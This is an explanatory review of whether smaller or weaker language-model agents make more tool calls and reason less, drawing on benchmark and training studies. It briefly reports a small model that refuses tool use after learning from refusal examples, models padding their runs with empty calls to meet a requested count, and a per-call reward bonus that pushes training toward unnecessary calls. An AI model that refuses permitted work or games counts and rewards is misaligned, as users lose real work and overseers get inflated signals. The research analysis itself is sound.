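A weaker model might act and think in different proportions from a stronger one for at least three reasons. It may use tool calls to find out what the stronger model would have worked out by reasoning (substitution). It may need more steps because each one achieves less (low yield). Or it may settle on an answer before it has enough evidence from either tool calls or reasoning (early commitment).

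| Explanation | Tool calls | Reasoning per call | Wrong answers | Effect of making the same model reason more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Substitution | More | Less | Not necessarily more | Fewer calls |
| Low yield | More | As much or more | More if it runs out of steps | Little change in calls |
| Early commitment | Fewer | Less | More | More checking and fewer errors |

Only substitution fully matches the popular claim about smaller models. The last column matters most, because counts of calls and tokens can't reliably distinguish substitution from low yield. A model may think little because it gains little from thinking, in which case more thinking wouldn't save any calls.

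Early commitment is easy to miss in a matched comparison because the errors it causes are in failed runs, which the comparison leaves out. Investigators can look for it in runs where a model gave a wrong answer with plenty of steps left.

Low yield resembles a low drift rate in the drift-diffusion model, and early commitment resembles a low boundary. Substitution has no counterpart there, because all the evidence comes from a single stream and there is no choice between sources.

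More than one explanation can hold for the same model. The planning agent built on Qwen3-8B fit the substitution explanation on GPQA and AIME, but much less so on MuSiQue. The web agent in *Thinking vs. Doing* showed signs of early commitment, since a prompt to reconsider made its runs longer and more successful. Shen and colleagues also produced early commitment through training. An agent trained with a limit of 5 steps often stopped too soon in tests that allowed many more. It was the same size as the agents that kept going, so stopping early needn't come from having few parameters.

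### Where the comparison with human decisions breaks down

Fitting the drift-diffusion model to an agent's runs might let us estimate its ability and caution, but it requires a measure of time. Reasoning tokens are the obvious candidate, and some evidence supports using them. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) describes work by de Varda and colleagues on seven kinds of reasoning task, in which models wrote longer reasoning on problems that took people longer. The correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.89, so tokens follow human time much more closely on some tasks than on others.

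Yet models can also write at length about simple inputs. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 often wrote around 1,000 tokens about simple sentences included for comparison with confusing ones. Many of its responses to the simple sentences ran to about 3,000 tokens.

Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) test this more directly in *Counting on Thinking*. They showed seven models a series of letters, one at a time, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. This is close to the moving-dots task, and the best method is to keep a running count that weights every letter equally. When the models answered immediately, they did little better than guessing, or worse, and relied too much on the last few letters. When they thought first, they weighted all the letters nearly equally and did better.

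The models thought longer when the two counts were close, as a person would, but the number of letters affected thinking time far more. The models seem to have recounted from the beginning, while a person who had been counting along would already have the total. Long reasoning can therefore reflect a lot of material to reread rather than a hard decision. This complicates comparisons between agents, because a model that makes more tool calls also has more material in its context to reread.

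The drift-diffusion model also assumes that each moment brings new evidence, which the person adds to a running total. But tool results often overlap. In the example with answers A and B, a second check raised accuracy to 78.4% only because its errors were independent of the first check's. If both checks had used the same faulty script, accuracy would have stayed at 70%. Similarly, ten search results that copy one article provide little more information than the article itself. Agents can also lose evidence. The web agent in *Thinking vs. Doing* could see only the three most recent pages and a list of its past actions.

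A failed edit can break the program that an agent is trying to repair, whereas watching dots doesn't change them. The evidence an agent sees next therefore depends on what it has already done, and its choices partly determine how quickly it learns. A model might interpret results well but still learn slowly because it opens the wrong files.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated these two skills in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. Players chose which of four buttons to press, and each press showed red or green. One button showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, players had to name the unusual button. The best possible strategy succeeds in 67.8% of games, and human players averaged about 61%.

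Guiomar and colleagues calculated what a perfect reasoner would have concluded from each player's presses. From this they worked out how much success the player lost by pressing uninformative buttons and how much by drawing the wrong conclusion.

| Points of success lost through | Humans | Models with extended reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of buttons | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| Final conclusion | 5.8 | 2.9 |

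In the eight models tested at both low and high reasoning effort, more reasoning cut the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 points but the loss from poor button choices by only 3.0. The smaller improvement wasn't due to a lack of reasoning about the buttons. One model, gpt-oss-20b, used about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens on the presses and 2,000 to 5,000 on the final answer.

Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a model of the players' habits to their choices. Weak performers tended to give too much weight to either early or recent evidence, and to give the evidence they had gathered little weight in their final answer. Several also kept pressing the same button. More reasoning usually reduced these habits. Because the game fixed the number of presses, it can't show whether a model would have stopped too early. It does show how a model can reason at length and still have low yield, since a model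 that chooses uninformative buttons needs more presses to learn the same amount.

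## Whether smaller models make more tool calls on the same task

Counting tool calls can test the first part of the popular claim, that smaller models act more. The content of the extra calls may suggest which of the three explanations fits.

### How TAE-Bench labels each call

The most detailed evidence comes from TAE-Bench, the set of 191 tasks on which Liu and colleagues tested 27 models. In the 148 routine tasks, the agent follows explicit rules, for example by applying a reimbursement policy to receipts. In the 43 strategy tasks, it has to work out something not stated in the materials, such as which holiday calendar explains the hours in a spreadsheet. Every model has the same 27 tools, for things such as reading documents, running code and extracting text from images.

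Three experts solved each task independently. The researchers then combined the solutions into an evidence graph, a map of the facts, intermediate results and file changes that can contribute to the answer. The 191 graphs contain 11,846 of these items, each with an automatic check. For example, a receipt total counts as found only if the figure comes from the right receipt, but the agent can get it by looking at the image or running a text scanner on it. The graphs include alternative routes, so an agent doesn't have to work the way the experts did.

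A program compares each run with the map and gives every call one of four labels:

- Error: the call failed.
- Repeat: the call used the same tool and the same inputs as an earlier successful call.
- Effective: the call was the first to bring in an item on the map, or it prepared for a call that did, for instance by writing a script that later produced a needed figure.
- Redundant: the call succeeded and wasn't a repeat, but it contributed nothing new from the map.

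The effective interaction rate of a run is the share of its calls that are effective, excluding the final submission. A model's overall rate is the average over the tasks it solved.

The two agents that looked for the wrong total in three sales files show how this works. If the map includes each file's true total, both of the first agent's calls are effective, a rate of 100%. The second agent's failed script is an error and its second look at South is a repeat, so seven of its nine calls are effective, or 78%. A high rate doesn't require few calls, since without those two calls the second agent would also score 100%, with seven calls to the first agent's two.

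Under these labels, finding a known fact again by a different method counts as redundant, even if checking it was sensible. The maps may also leave out some useful exploration. Liu and colleagues describe a procedure for auditing the labels against human judgment, but they don't report results from it.

### Size and the number of calls

To compare models that solved different tasks, Liu and colleagues fitted a simple equation to the successful runs:

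log(1 + calls) = task effect + model effect

The task effect measures how many calls a task tends to require from any model, and the model effect measures how far a particular model's count differs from that. The equation assumes that a long task lengthens every model's run by about the same proportion, which may be wrong if weaker models struggle more on long tasks.

Among the nine models with comparable published sizes, larger models tended to make fewer calls in fewer rounds. Total parameters had a correlation of −0.72 with the model effect for calls and −0.78 with the model effect for rounds. Active parameters gave almost the same results (−0.71 and −0.77). The correlation with calls stayed negative when the researchers left out any one company's models, although it weakened to −0.57 in one case.

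The sample has only nine models, in six different sizes. In a sample of nine, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation of 0.72 or stronger about 3% of the time, and even that figure assumes that models from the same company are independent. Size accounted for 63% of the variation in the model effect for calls when the researchers fitted and tested the relationship on the same nine models, but only 38% when they predicted each model from the other eight.

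The more serious limitation is that none of the nine models is small. The smallest, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, has 309 billion parameters and uses 15 billion of them per token. Many people who ask about small models mean ones that run on a laptop, with perhaps 8 or 30 billion parameters in total. These data don't show whether the trend continues down to that size or reverses, as it might if very weak models tend to give up early.

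The number of tool calls can fall without any change in model size. Kimi-K3.1-Pro is as large as the older Kimi-K3, but on the 127 tasks that both solved, it averaged 26.96 calls and Kimi-K3 averaged 29.73. The difference in rounds was larger on 49 shared tasks that included images, where Kimi-K3.1-Pro needed 13.82 rounds and Kimi-K3 needed 25.84.

### Pairs of models on the same tasks

Liu and colleagues also made matched comparisons of six pairs of models.

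| Model | Calls | Compared with | Calls | Shared tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 35.95 | Gemini-4-Argon | 16.43 | 105 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21.63 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 14.43 | 95 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 18.92 | GPT-6 Astra | 15.16 | 158 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 33.13 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 28.53 | 102 |
| Kimi-K3 | 29.73 | Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 26.96 | 127 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 26.83 | Qwen4-Max | 26.57 | 127 |

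The MiMo pair is the best test of size, because the two models come from the same release and their published sizes differ. Pro has 3.3 times as many parameters as Flash, and Flash made 16% more calls. The gap was still 2.92 calls after the researchers removed the 5% of tasks on which Pro saved the most calls, so a few extreme tasks don't explain it.

The much larger gap between the Gemini models is harder to interpret. They belong to different generations, so the newer model may have benefited from better training as well as from any difference in size, and Google hasn't published the models' sizes.

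Haiku made 50% more calls than Sonnet, but it also solved more tasks overall, 126 against 117, so its extra calls aren't a sign of lower ability in general.

Liu and colleagues compared 22 pairs of models from the same family that shared at least 30 solved tasks and differed in overall accuracy by at least 5 percentage points. The more accurate model made fewer calls in 19 pairs, but it used fewer rounds in only 14. Many models appear in several pairs, so this is weaker evidence than 22 separate experiments would provide. It still supports fairly well the claim that smaller models act more, if "smaller" means "less accurate" and acting is measured in calls rather than rounds.

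### Whether the extra calls are trial and error

On the tasks they shared, MiMo Flash made 4.60 more calls than MiMo Pro. Redundant calls account for 82.3% of that difference, and repeats and errors for only 7.7%. The rest is a small difference in effective calls. Hunyuan hy4, from the Chinese company Tencent, made 9.08 more calls than Qwen3.8-Max on their shared tasks. Redundant calls account for 83.6% of that difference, and repeats and errors for just 0.9%.

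These figures are evidence against trial and error if the term means issuing commands that fail or running the same command again. But the definition of a repeat is very strict. If an agent changes one number in a script and runs it again, that counts as a new call, which is classed as redundant if the output contains nothing useful. The redundant category could therefore include a lot of trial and error, along with careful checking and searches in the wrong place.

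Flash and Pro opened files and documents about equally often, at 10.43 and 10.42 calls per task. Flash ran Python code 8.22 times per task and Pro 4.98 times, which accounts for about 70% of the gap in their total tool calls. Flash's longest stretch of rounds spent only running code was also longer, averaging 7.41 rounds against Pro's 5.85. An agent could produce this pattern by repeatedly running a script and adjusting it based on the result, or by checking its work in several ways.

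In individual runs, extra calls came from both trial and error and caution. Kimi-K3 used trial and error in a task about wind and solar power. It made 19 requests to enlarge an image without specifying which part. Eleven failed and the other eight returned the whole image. It needed 70 calls, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro needed 29. In another task, Kimi-K3.1-Pro had to read values from plots and made extra calls out of caution. It measured the values pixel by pixel and kept refining them after it had all the ones it needed. GPT-6.1 Terra read them off enlarged images, and both models were right.

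The same two Kimi models also differed on a geometry task that asked them to identify a structure from a picture. Kimi-K3.1-Pro built complete models of the candidates and compared each one with the picture. One candidate matched to within 2 pixels and the others were off by about 13, so it had its answer after 35 calls. Kimi-K3 collected local observations for 64 calls, then submitted a candidate that contradicted them. A well-chosen test can save many calls, as the substitution explanation requires, but size didn't explain the difference here. Liu and colleagues selected these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common each pattern is.

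Evidence about much smaller models comes from *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, in which Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 154,000 runs by 38 models, mostly on software repair tasks. For the repair tasks, they compared the agent's code after every edit with known working fixes and calculated what share of the closest fix was still missing. An edit that increases that share is a step back, and an agent that tries one fix after another should take many steps back.

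The table shows what share of the edits that changed the distance to a fix were steps back. It covers successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems.

| Smaller or cheaper model | Steps back | Larger or more expensive model | Steps back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.2% | GPT-OSS 120B | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 4.2% | Qwen3-Coder 480B | 6.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.2% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.5% |
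| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.9% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2% |

In both pairs with published sizes, the smaller model stepped back less often. The same was true on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 731 problems, where all the rates were lower. The rates also differed much more between model families than within them.

This is evidence against the idea that small models blunder toward a solution, but it leaves out failed runs, where blundering is most likely. It also counts only edits, so an agent could run dozens of fruitless searches and none would count as a step back. Stepping back can be a sign of skill, too. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro undid a correct fix to see how the program behaved without it, and found a second bug that way.

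### Exceptions, habits and instructions

More capable models don't always make fewer calls. On the 91 tasks that three Claude models all solved, Haiku 5.5 averaged 20.76 calls, Sonnet 5.5 averaged 13.81 and Opus 5.5 averaged 14.46. Opus made slightly more calls than Sonnet on these tasks, even though it was more capable overall, solving 156 of the 191 tasks to Sonnet's 117.

Equally accurate models can also differ widely in how many tool calls they make. Qwen3.8-Max and Hunyuan hy4 each solved 136 tasks, but Hunyuan made 36% more calls on the 117 tasks that both solved. Kimi-K3.1-Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved 28 of the 43 strategy tasks, with Kimi averaging 62.4 calls and Astra 26.2. Those averages include failed runs and aren't a matched comparison, but both models failed 15 tasks, so a difference in failure rates can't explain the gap. Kimi is among the largest models with a published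 size.

The order of the two MiMo models reverses on strategy tasks, where Pro averaged 67.5 calls and Flash 49.1, again including failed runs. One possible reason is that Flash gives up sooner. On the 52 tasks that both models failed, Pro continued for 62 rounds and Flash for 44. But in the eight cases where both submitted a wrong answer, Flash took longer (96.5 rounds against 86.9). The gap depends heavily on how the runs ended, so it's weak evidence that Flash commits to an answer early.

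Each company's models seem to have characteristic habits in how they use tools. Liu and colleagues measured how much the mix of tools differed between models on shared tasks, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The difference averaged 0.379 for pairs from the same company and 0.446 for pairs from different companies, a modest gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. On 48 tasks that ten GPT and Claude models all solved, the GPT models used about 10 percentage points more of their calls to read files and documents and about 15 points fewer to run code.

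Models from the same company can organize their calls very differently. On 151 shared tasks, GPT-6.1 Terra sent 58% of its calls in batches, while GPT-6 Astra sent 3%.

Instructions can also change the number of calls. While developing their harness, Gupta and colleagues found that Claude models reasoned less and used tools more when the prompt told them to "make 50+ tool calls" or said that 100 was ideal. With the same prompt, Gemini and Grok models often made empty calls until they reached the requested number. A general instruction to use tools as much as possible worked better for them. These observations come from practical experience, not a controlled experiment, but they show that a prompt can easily increase the number of calls without the extra calls adding any information.

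Tool design has similar effects. Gupta and colleagues' harness gave Grok 4.2 a tool that could only create new files inside the project folder. About 44% of the model's calls to it failed because the model tried to save temporary scripts elsewhere or overwrite existing files. A more permissive tool would have prevented those failures at any model size.

Raw totals from other benchmarks are hard to interpret for the same reasons. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 made 168 web searches and 110 page visits, while Qwen3-Max achieved comparable coverage with 61 and 59. Those totals aren't limited to tasks both models solved, so part of the difference may come from long failed attempts.

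### When stronger models search more

On some tasks the pattern is reversed. *GSM-Agent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) turns grade-school math problems into search tasks. The agent sees only a question, such as how much more Kelly paid than Becky in May 1990, and has to find the relevant prices, quantities and discounts among 32,315 documents. Each search returns five documents, and the agent can ask for more. The arithmetic is easy, so the main difficulty is finding the facts.

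| Model | Correct | Tool calls | Found every relevant document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 68.5% | 13.33 | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 9.98 | 52% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.0% | 7.39 | 42% |
| Grok-4 | 53.0% | 7.19 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.3% | 2.93 | 25% |
| Kimi-K2 | 37.4% | 5.41 | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 22.7% | 1.92 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.4% | 0.94 | 8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.5% | 2.07 | 9% |

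The most accurate models made the most calls. DeepSeek-V3 averaged less than one call per question, so it answered some questions without searching. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may make more calls.

The results don't contradict the matched comparisons from TAE-Bench, because Zhu and colleagues averaged over all runs, including failures. Failed runs tend to be long in TAE-Bench, but the weaker models in GSM-Agent mostly failed after very few searches. The same model could easily make extra calls on tasks it eventually solves and stop too soon on tasks where the missing information isn't obvious.

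Persistence matters so much in this test because a typical question depends on about four documents. Suppose each search for a particular document has a fixed, independent chance of finding it. The chance of finding all four is then as follows.

| Searches per document | Each search works 40% of the time | Each search works 90% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3% | 66% |
| 2 | 17% | 96% |
| 3 | 38% | 99.6% |
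| 5 | 72% | almost 100% |

The value of repeated searching depends on how reliable the searches are. When they are unreliable, an agent that stops after one attempt per document almost always fails, and even a fifth attempt is worthwhile. A third attempt adds very little when searches are reliable.

Zhu and colleagues' results with smaller databases fit this reasoning. When they cut the database to a sixteenth of its size, which makes each search more likely to succeed, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 25% to 54% correct while still averaging about two calls. Because o3, which makes more calls, improved only from 68% to 80%, its lead over Gemini shrank from 43 points to 26.

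### When more calls help

If weaker models fail only because they stop too soon, making them continue should raise their accuracy. Zhu and colleagues tried this with three models by telling them to keep searching whenever they were about to finish.

| Model | Tool calls | Found every relevant document | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.07 → 21.48 | 9% → 20% | 12.5% → 25.5% |
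| Kimi-K2 | 5.41 → 24.82 | 24% → 44% | 37.4% → 40.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.10 → 6.15 | 17% → 32% | 20.0% → 13.0% |

All three models found every document about twice as often, but only Scout became clearly more accurate. Each test used a sample of 100 questions, so Kimi-K2's gain of less than 3 points could be chance. Early commitment explains part of Scout's poor performance. It explains Kimi-K2's much less well, because the extra searches found the missing documents but didn't lead to many more right answers. Low yield is a better explanation for Kimi-K2, which seems to have trouble using the evidence as well as finding it.

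Strong models can also search too much. When Zhu and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt, GPT-5's average rose from 9.98 to 17.02 calls, while its accuracy fell from 67% to 57%. o3's average rose from 13.33 to 22.6 calls, and its accuracy barely changed. Even with the original prompt, o3 made an average of 4.89 more calls after it had found every relevant document.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the quality of searches matters more than their number. They divided the documents into 250 topics and recorded whether each call explored a new topic, stayed on the current one or returned to an earlier one. More accurate models returned to earlier topics more often. This is partly because returning to a topic takes at least three calls, and many of the weaker models averaged about two.

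Returning to an earlier topic isn't enough by itself, either. When Kimi-K2 had to keep searching, 32% of its calls returned to an earlier topic, compared with 25% for o3 under the normal prompt, but Kimi-K2 still answered only 40% of the questions correctly. What the agent does when it returns matters more. On the question about Kelly and Becky, o3 first searched for a payment "ledger", which led to the right topic but missed the document it needed. Two searches later, it returned to the topic with a simpler query about Becky's payment and found the record of her discount.

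## Whether smaller models think less between calls

The evidence that smaller models think less between calls is much weaker than the evidence that they act more. The most direct evidence comes from *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, a study of two models that learned to solve math, science and programming problems with a tool that runs code.

### The reactive and deliberative modes

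The study tracked the number of tool calls and the length of the models' output per round during training. The strongest models consistently worked in a deliberative mode, writing more text per round and making fewer calls, while the weaker ones were mostly in a reactive mode. More than 70% of calls in the deliberative mode succeeded, a much higher share than in the reactive mode.

These results support the claim only if "smaller" means "weaker" rather than "with fewer parameters". The newer model, Qwen3-4B, has 4 billion parameters to Qwen2.5-7B's 7 billion, but it did much better on the 2025 AIME problems.

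| Accuracy on AIME 2025 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without tools, before training | 10.0% | 47.4% |
| With tools, before training | 5.6% | 16.3% |
| With tools, after imitating example runs | 18.2% | 29.8% |

Both models then went through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high reward. The 4B model reached 68.1%. The 7B model stopped improving on the same problems until it trained on a set matched to its ability. The strongest runs, which were the deliberative ones, therefore came from the smaller model.

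Training also made a large difference, as the same 4B model reached only 40.9% with a more basic training recipe. The recipes also differed in whether they penalized very long outputs, so a run's mode may reflect the model's ability, the recipe or both.

The study doesn't show that longer thinking made the calls succeed. It counted any call that executed correctly as successful, and a model that writes better code will have more successful calls however long it thinks first.

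Output length is also an imperfect measure of thinking because it includes the code that the model sends to the tool, so a long round may contain a long script and very little reasoning. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) measured how agents built on Gemma and Qwen models divided their output. Without a separate thinking stage, tool calls made up 70% to 98% of the output. With thinking switched on, thinking made up only 29% to 41% of Qwen's output.

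### A small model that stopped calling tools

The same study also trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a version of the 4B model that its developer had optimized for long reasoning. The model did well on AIME from the start but hardly ever called the tool, and its average number of calls fell to zero during training even though the reward included a bonus for each call. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally, and this model made almost no calls to reward.

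After the researchers trained the model to imitate runs that used tools, it kept using tools during reinforcement learning, but its final accuracy was about the same as the ordinary 4B model's.

Two versions of a model with the same number of parameters therefore behaved in opposite ways. The long-reasoning version's behavior resembles the substitution explanation, because it did in text what the other version did partly with code, but here it was the small model that replaced calls with thinking.

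### How training sets the balance

The reward for a run in this study depended on whether the answer was right and on the number of tool calls, n:

- right answer: 1 + 0.1n
- wrong answer: −1 + 0.1n

The researchers capped the bonus so that a model couldn't collect unlimited reward by calling the tool. Two of the three recipes also subtracted a penalty that was zero for most outputs and grew to 1 as the output approached the maximum length.

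A bonus of 0.1 per call can have a large effect on training, even though the scores for a right and a wrong answer differ by 2. The training method runs the model several times on the same problem and reinforces the runs that score above the group's average. Suppose four runs all give the right answer, with 1, 1, 2 and 4 calls. They score 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4, so the average is 1.2 and training reinforces the run with four calls. The method also divides each difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which gives the four-call run an advantage of 1.63. In a group where half the answers are right and every run makes the same number of calls, a right answer gets an advantage of only 1. On problems that a model always solves, training can therefore push it strongly toward making unnecessary calls.

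Some developers instead discourage long runs. According to Liu and colleagues, the training of MiMo-V2.6 penalized successful runs that were too long. The MiMo pair provided the best evidence that larger models make fewer calls, but its call counts partly reflect what the developer chose to reward.

The examples a model imitates before reinforcement learning also matter. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, each on a different set of 2,000 example runs. The model answered questions about images and charts, and could enlarge part of an image or run code. The sets had about the same total length but differed in how many calls each tool-using run contained. All three versions then went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only right answers.

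| Calls per example | Reasoning tokens before each call | Questions where the trained model used a tool | Calls when it did | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 623 | 75.0% | 1.3 | 67.7% |
| 2 or 3 | 302 | 20.8% | 3.0 | 67.7% |
| 4 or more | 161 | 5.4% | 6.3 | 66.2% |

Three versions of the same model used tools in very different ways but had almost the same accuracy. The version trained on the most tool calls used tools least often.

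Hu and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of training. Let I be the share of runs that use a tool, C the accuracy of those runs, and D the accuracy of runs without a tool. The share then changes at a rate of

I × (1 − I) × (C − D)

Tool use becomes more common only if it leads to right answers more often than working without tools. If half of all runs use a tool, and 40% of these are right compared with 60% of the others, the share using a tool falls by 5 percentage points per unit of training time. This fits what happened. Before reinforcement learning, giving tools to the version trained on four or more calls lowered its accuracy from 63.5% to 43.5%, while tools made almost no difference for the version trained on single calls.

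In the versions trained on several calls, the runs that still used tools after reinforcement learning also had more reasoning before the first call. It rose from 266 to 385 tokens in the version trained on four or more calls, and from 306 to 391 in the version trained on two or three.

A small model can also learn to act quickly from a large one. *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes training models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters to imitate the successful runs of a 32-billion-parameter agent. The large model usually began by setting out what it needed to find when it reasoned step by step without tools, but as an agent it often began with a statement such as "I will calculate the sum". It also solved fewer of a set of 500 mathematics problems as an agent (69.2%) than when it reasoned without tools (79.2%).

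To get more planning into the training examples, Kang and colleagues made the large model begin each run with the first step of its step-by-step answer. Small models trained on the new runs scored 0.7 to 2.4 points higher on average and made fewer searches. They seem to have replaced some searches with thinking, but this didn't always help. Kang and colleagues suspect that they sometimes stated facts from memory when they should have looked them up.

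The smaller of these trained models also searched less than the larger ones and often relied on the first document they found, even when it didn't contain the answer. In those cases they committed too early, after acting too little as well as thinking too little.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, argue more broadly that small open models don't reason about what a call does, so they reread information they already have, repeat changes and delete things without asking. But the paper also shows how easily training data can change a small model's behavior. One small model learned not to call tools from examples of refusals in widely used training data, which cut its accuracy on part of a standard tool-calling benchmark from 88.0% to 31.4%. Filtering out those examples brought its accuracy back to 84.8%.

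### Cheaper models that reason more

"Less reasoning" can mean less per call, less per task or less per unit of progress. The tests by Liu and colleagues make it possible to compare GPT-6 Astra with the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra on all three measures. Both models solved 158 of the tasks.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Terra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool calls per task | 15.16 | 18.92 |
| Reasoning tokens per task | 693 | 1,049 |
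| Reasoning tokens per call | 46 | 55 |
| Reasoning tokens per round | about 44 | about 109 |
| Reasoning tokens per effective call | about 56 | about 77 |

The figures per round are approximate because the published round counts cover a slightly different set of 151 tasks. The last row counts each call that TAE-Bench labels effective as one unit of progress. It is a rough estimate because it uses each model's share of effective calls on routine tasks, which make up most but not all of the 158 tasks.

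Terra acted more and also thought more by every measure. The difference is largest per round because Terra often sent many calls at once, which concentrated its thinking in fewer rounds. This pattern fits low yield better than substitution, since the extra calls didn't come with less reasoning.

The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size, though, because OpenAI hasn't published either model's parameter count and the two are almost equally capable. Astra solved 166 of the 191 tasks and Terra solved 164. But the comparison does show that a cheaper model can make more calls without thinking less.

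Other families show a similar pattern. *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026) reports how much text agents generated, including reasoning, in sessions of up to an hour on three datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 76% to 81% more than the more expensive Claude Opus 4.7. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote more than DeepSeek V4 Pro on all three datasets, by 2% to 87%. These are totals per session, so the extra text may come from more rounds rather than longer thinking in each one.

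The open model gpt-oss-20b was very different, averaging fewer than 2,000 tokens on every dataset. The larger gpt-oss-120b averaged about 100. Neither could have done much thinking or acting, and size wasn't the reason.

A better test of size compares models within one family on the same measure. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) compared Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that the 4-billion-parameter model reasoned longest per turn. In this family, whether a smaller model thinks more or less than a larger one depends on which two sizes are compared.

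### What token counts leave out

A model can use few tokens because it works efficiently or because it stops before finishing the task. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports both in Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 office and technical tasks built from 32 real applications. Most of the 17 model configurations tested generated between 5,000 and 10,000 output tokens per task. The Claude models and Grok-4 did well with fewer tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest success rate, at 38.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the fewest tokens and had the lowest success rate, at 3.7%.

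The number of turns helps distinguish the two cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 20.2 turns and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 8.3, so Gemini stopped much sooner. OpenAI's o4-mini generated more tokens than most models but solved only 14.8% of the tasks.

Li and colleagues suggest that the Claude models and Grok-4 relied more on observing their environment than on long internal reasoning. If so, some of the strongest agents of 2025 acted a lot and thought relatively little, as weak models are popularly said to do. But output tokens include the contents of emails, scripts and other tool calls as well as reasoning, so the token totals can't show whether this is true.

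A larger total can also come from either more text per turn or more turns. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) reports that higher reasoning effort produced more text in about the same number of turns on one benchmark, but more turns on another. Only the first result clearly means more thinking between actions.

Even an exact count of reasoning tokens wouldn't measure how good the reasoning is. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested models on 21 kinds of logic puzzle without tools. GPT-5 solved 54.3% of the puzzles, averaging about 12,900 tokens per attempt, and Kimi K2 solved 43.8%, averaging about 36,300. Including failed attempts, GPT-5 used about 23,700 tokens per puzzle solved, and Kimi K2, the weaker model, used about 83,000.

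To see what the models used their tokens for, Berdoz and colleagues broke the reasoning of open models into separate claims, checked them against the puzzle and mapped which claims led to which. In longer reasoning, the models did more work to verify the solution relative to the work of finding it. Length was not significantly related to how directly the claims led to the solution. Checking can be worthwhile, but progress doesn't grow in proportion to the number of times a model checks the same result.

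Experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that, for agents, reasoning per call is more informative than total reasoning. They took the example runs with four or more calls and kept about a quarter of the text. Choosing the runs with the most reasoning per call led to a final accuracy of 69.8%, compared with 65.2% for those with the most total reasoning. A run can have a high total just because it contains many calls, with little reasoning in each. Still, a random selection with a similar mix of sources, tools and lengths reached 68.4%, so reasoning per call explains only part of the benefit.

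The content of the reasoning before a call matters too. In a separate test, Hu and colleagues deleted about half of the reasoning from the examples, keeping the opening sentences and the last one before each call. Accuracy fell from 67.9% to 65.9%, even though they repeated the shortened examples to keep the total amount of reasoning about the same. The deleted sentences often explained why a call was necessary. For instance, a shortened example might still include the decision to enlarge a chart's axis but leave out that the answer depended on the units printed there.

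## What changes when the same model is made to think before acting

Comparing a small model with a large one can't show why the small one makes more calls, because the two usually differ in training as well as size. Switching reasoning on and off within one model keeps the parameters, tools and tasks the same, so if the model makes fewer calls when it thinks, the thinking is the likely cause. The substitution explanation predicts fewer calls, the low-yield explanation predicts little change, and the early-commitment explanation predicts more checking.

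Comparing the same model with thinking on and off is the closest thing to a direct test, but it isn't perfectly controlled. A model that thinks also does more computing before each action, and its developer may have trained it to behave differently in the two modes. The results show that thinking can replace tool calls, mainly when the context already contains what the model needs to know. On other tasks, thinking leads to more calls.

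### A fact that the model can work out or look up

*Computation, Not Memory* describes an experiment in a small file system with three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. The agent must archive every unlocked log file, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. It issues one command per turn and can use a turn to check whether a particular file is locked.

The agent sees every file's lock status at the start. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file and names the file, but doesn't report whether it is now locked. If a file starts out locked and the job flips it twice, the agent can work out that it is locked again by keeping track of the flips, or it can use a turn to check. Because the agent can get the same fact by thinking or by acting, this is a good task for testing whether one substitutes for the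 other.

The researchers ran two models in a reasoning mode, where the model thinks before each command, and a direct mode, where it writes only the command. The ranges below cover three versions of the reasoning mode, which kept different amounts of the model's earlier text in the context.

| | Qwen3-8B, direct | Qwen3-8B, reasoning | Qwen3.5-9B, direct | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
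| Attempts to move or delete a file that broke the lock rule | 22.8% | 1.4–2.3% | 15.2% | 3.4–4.8% |
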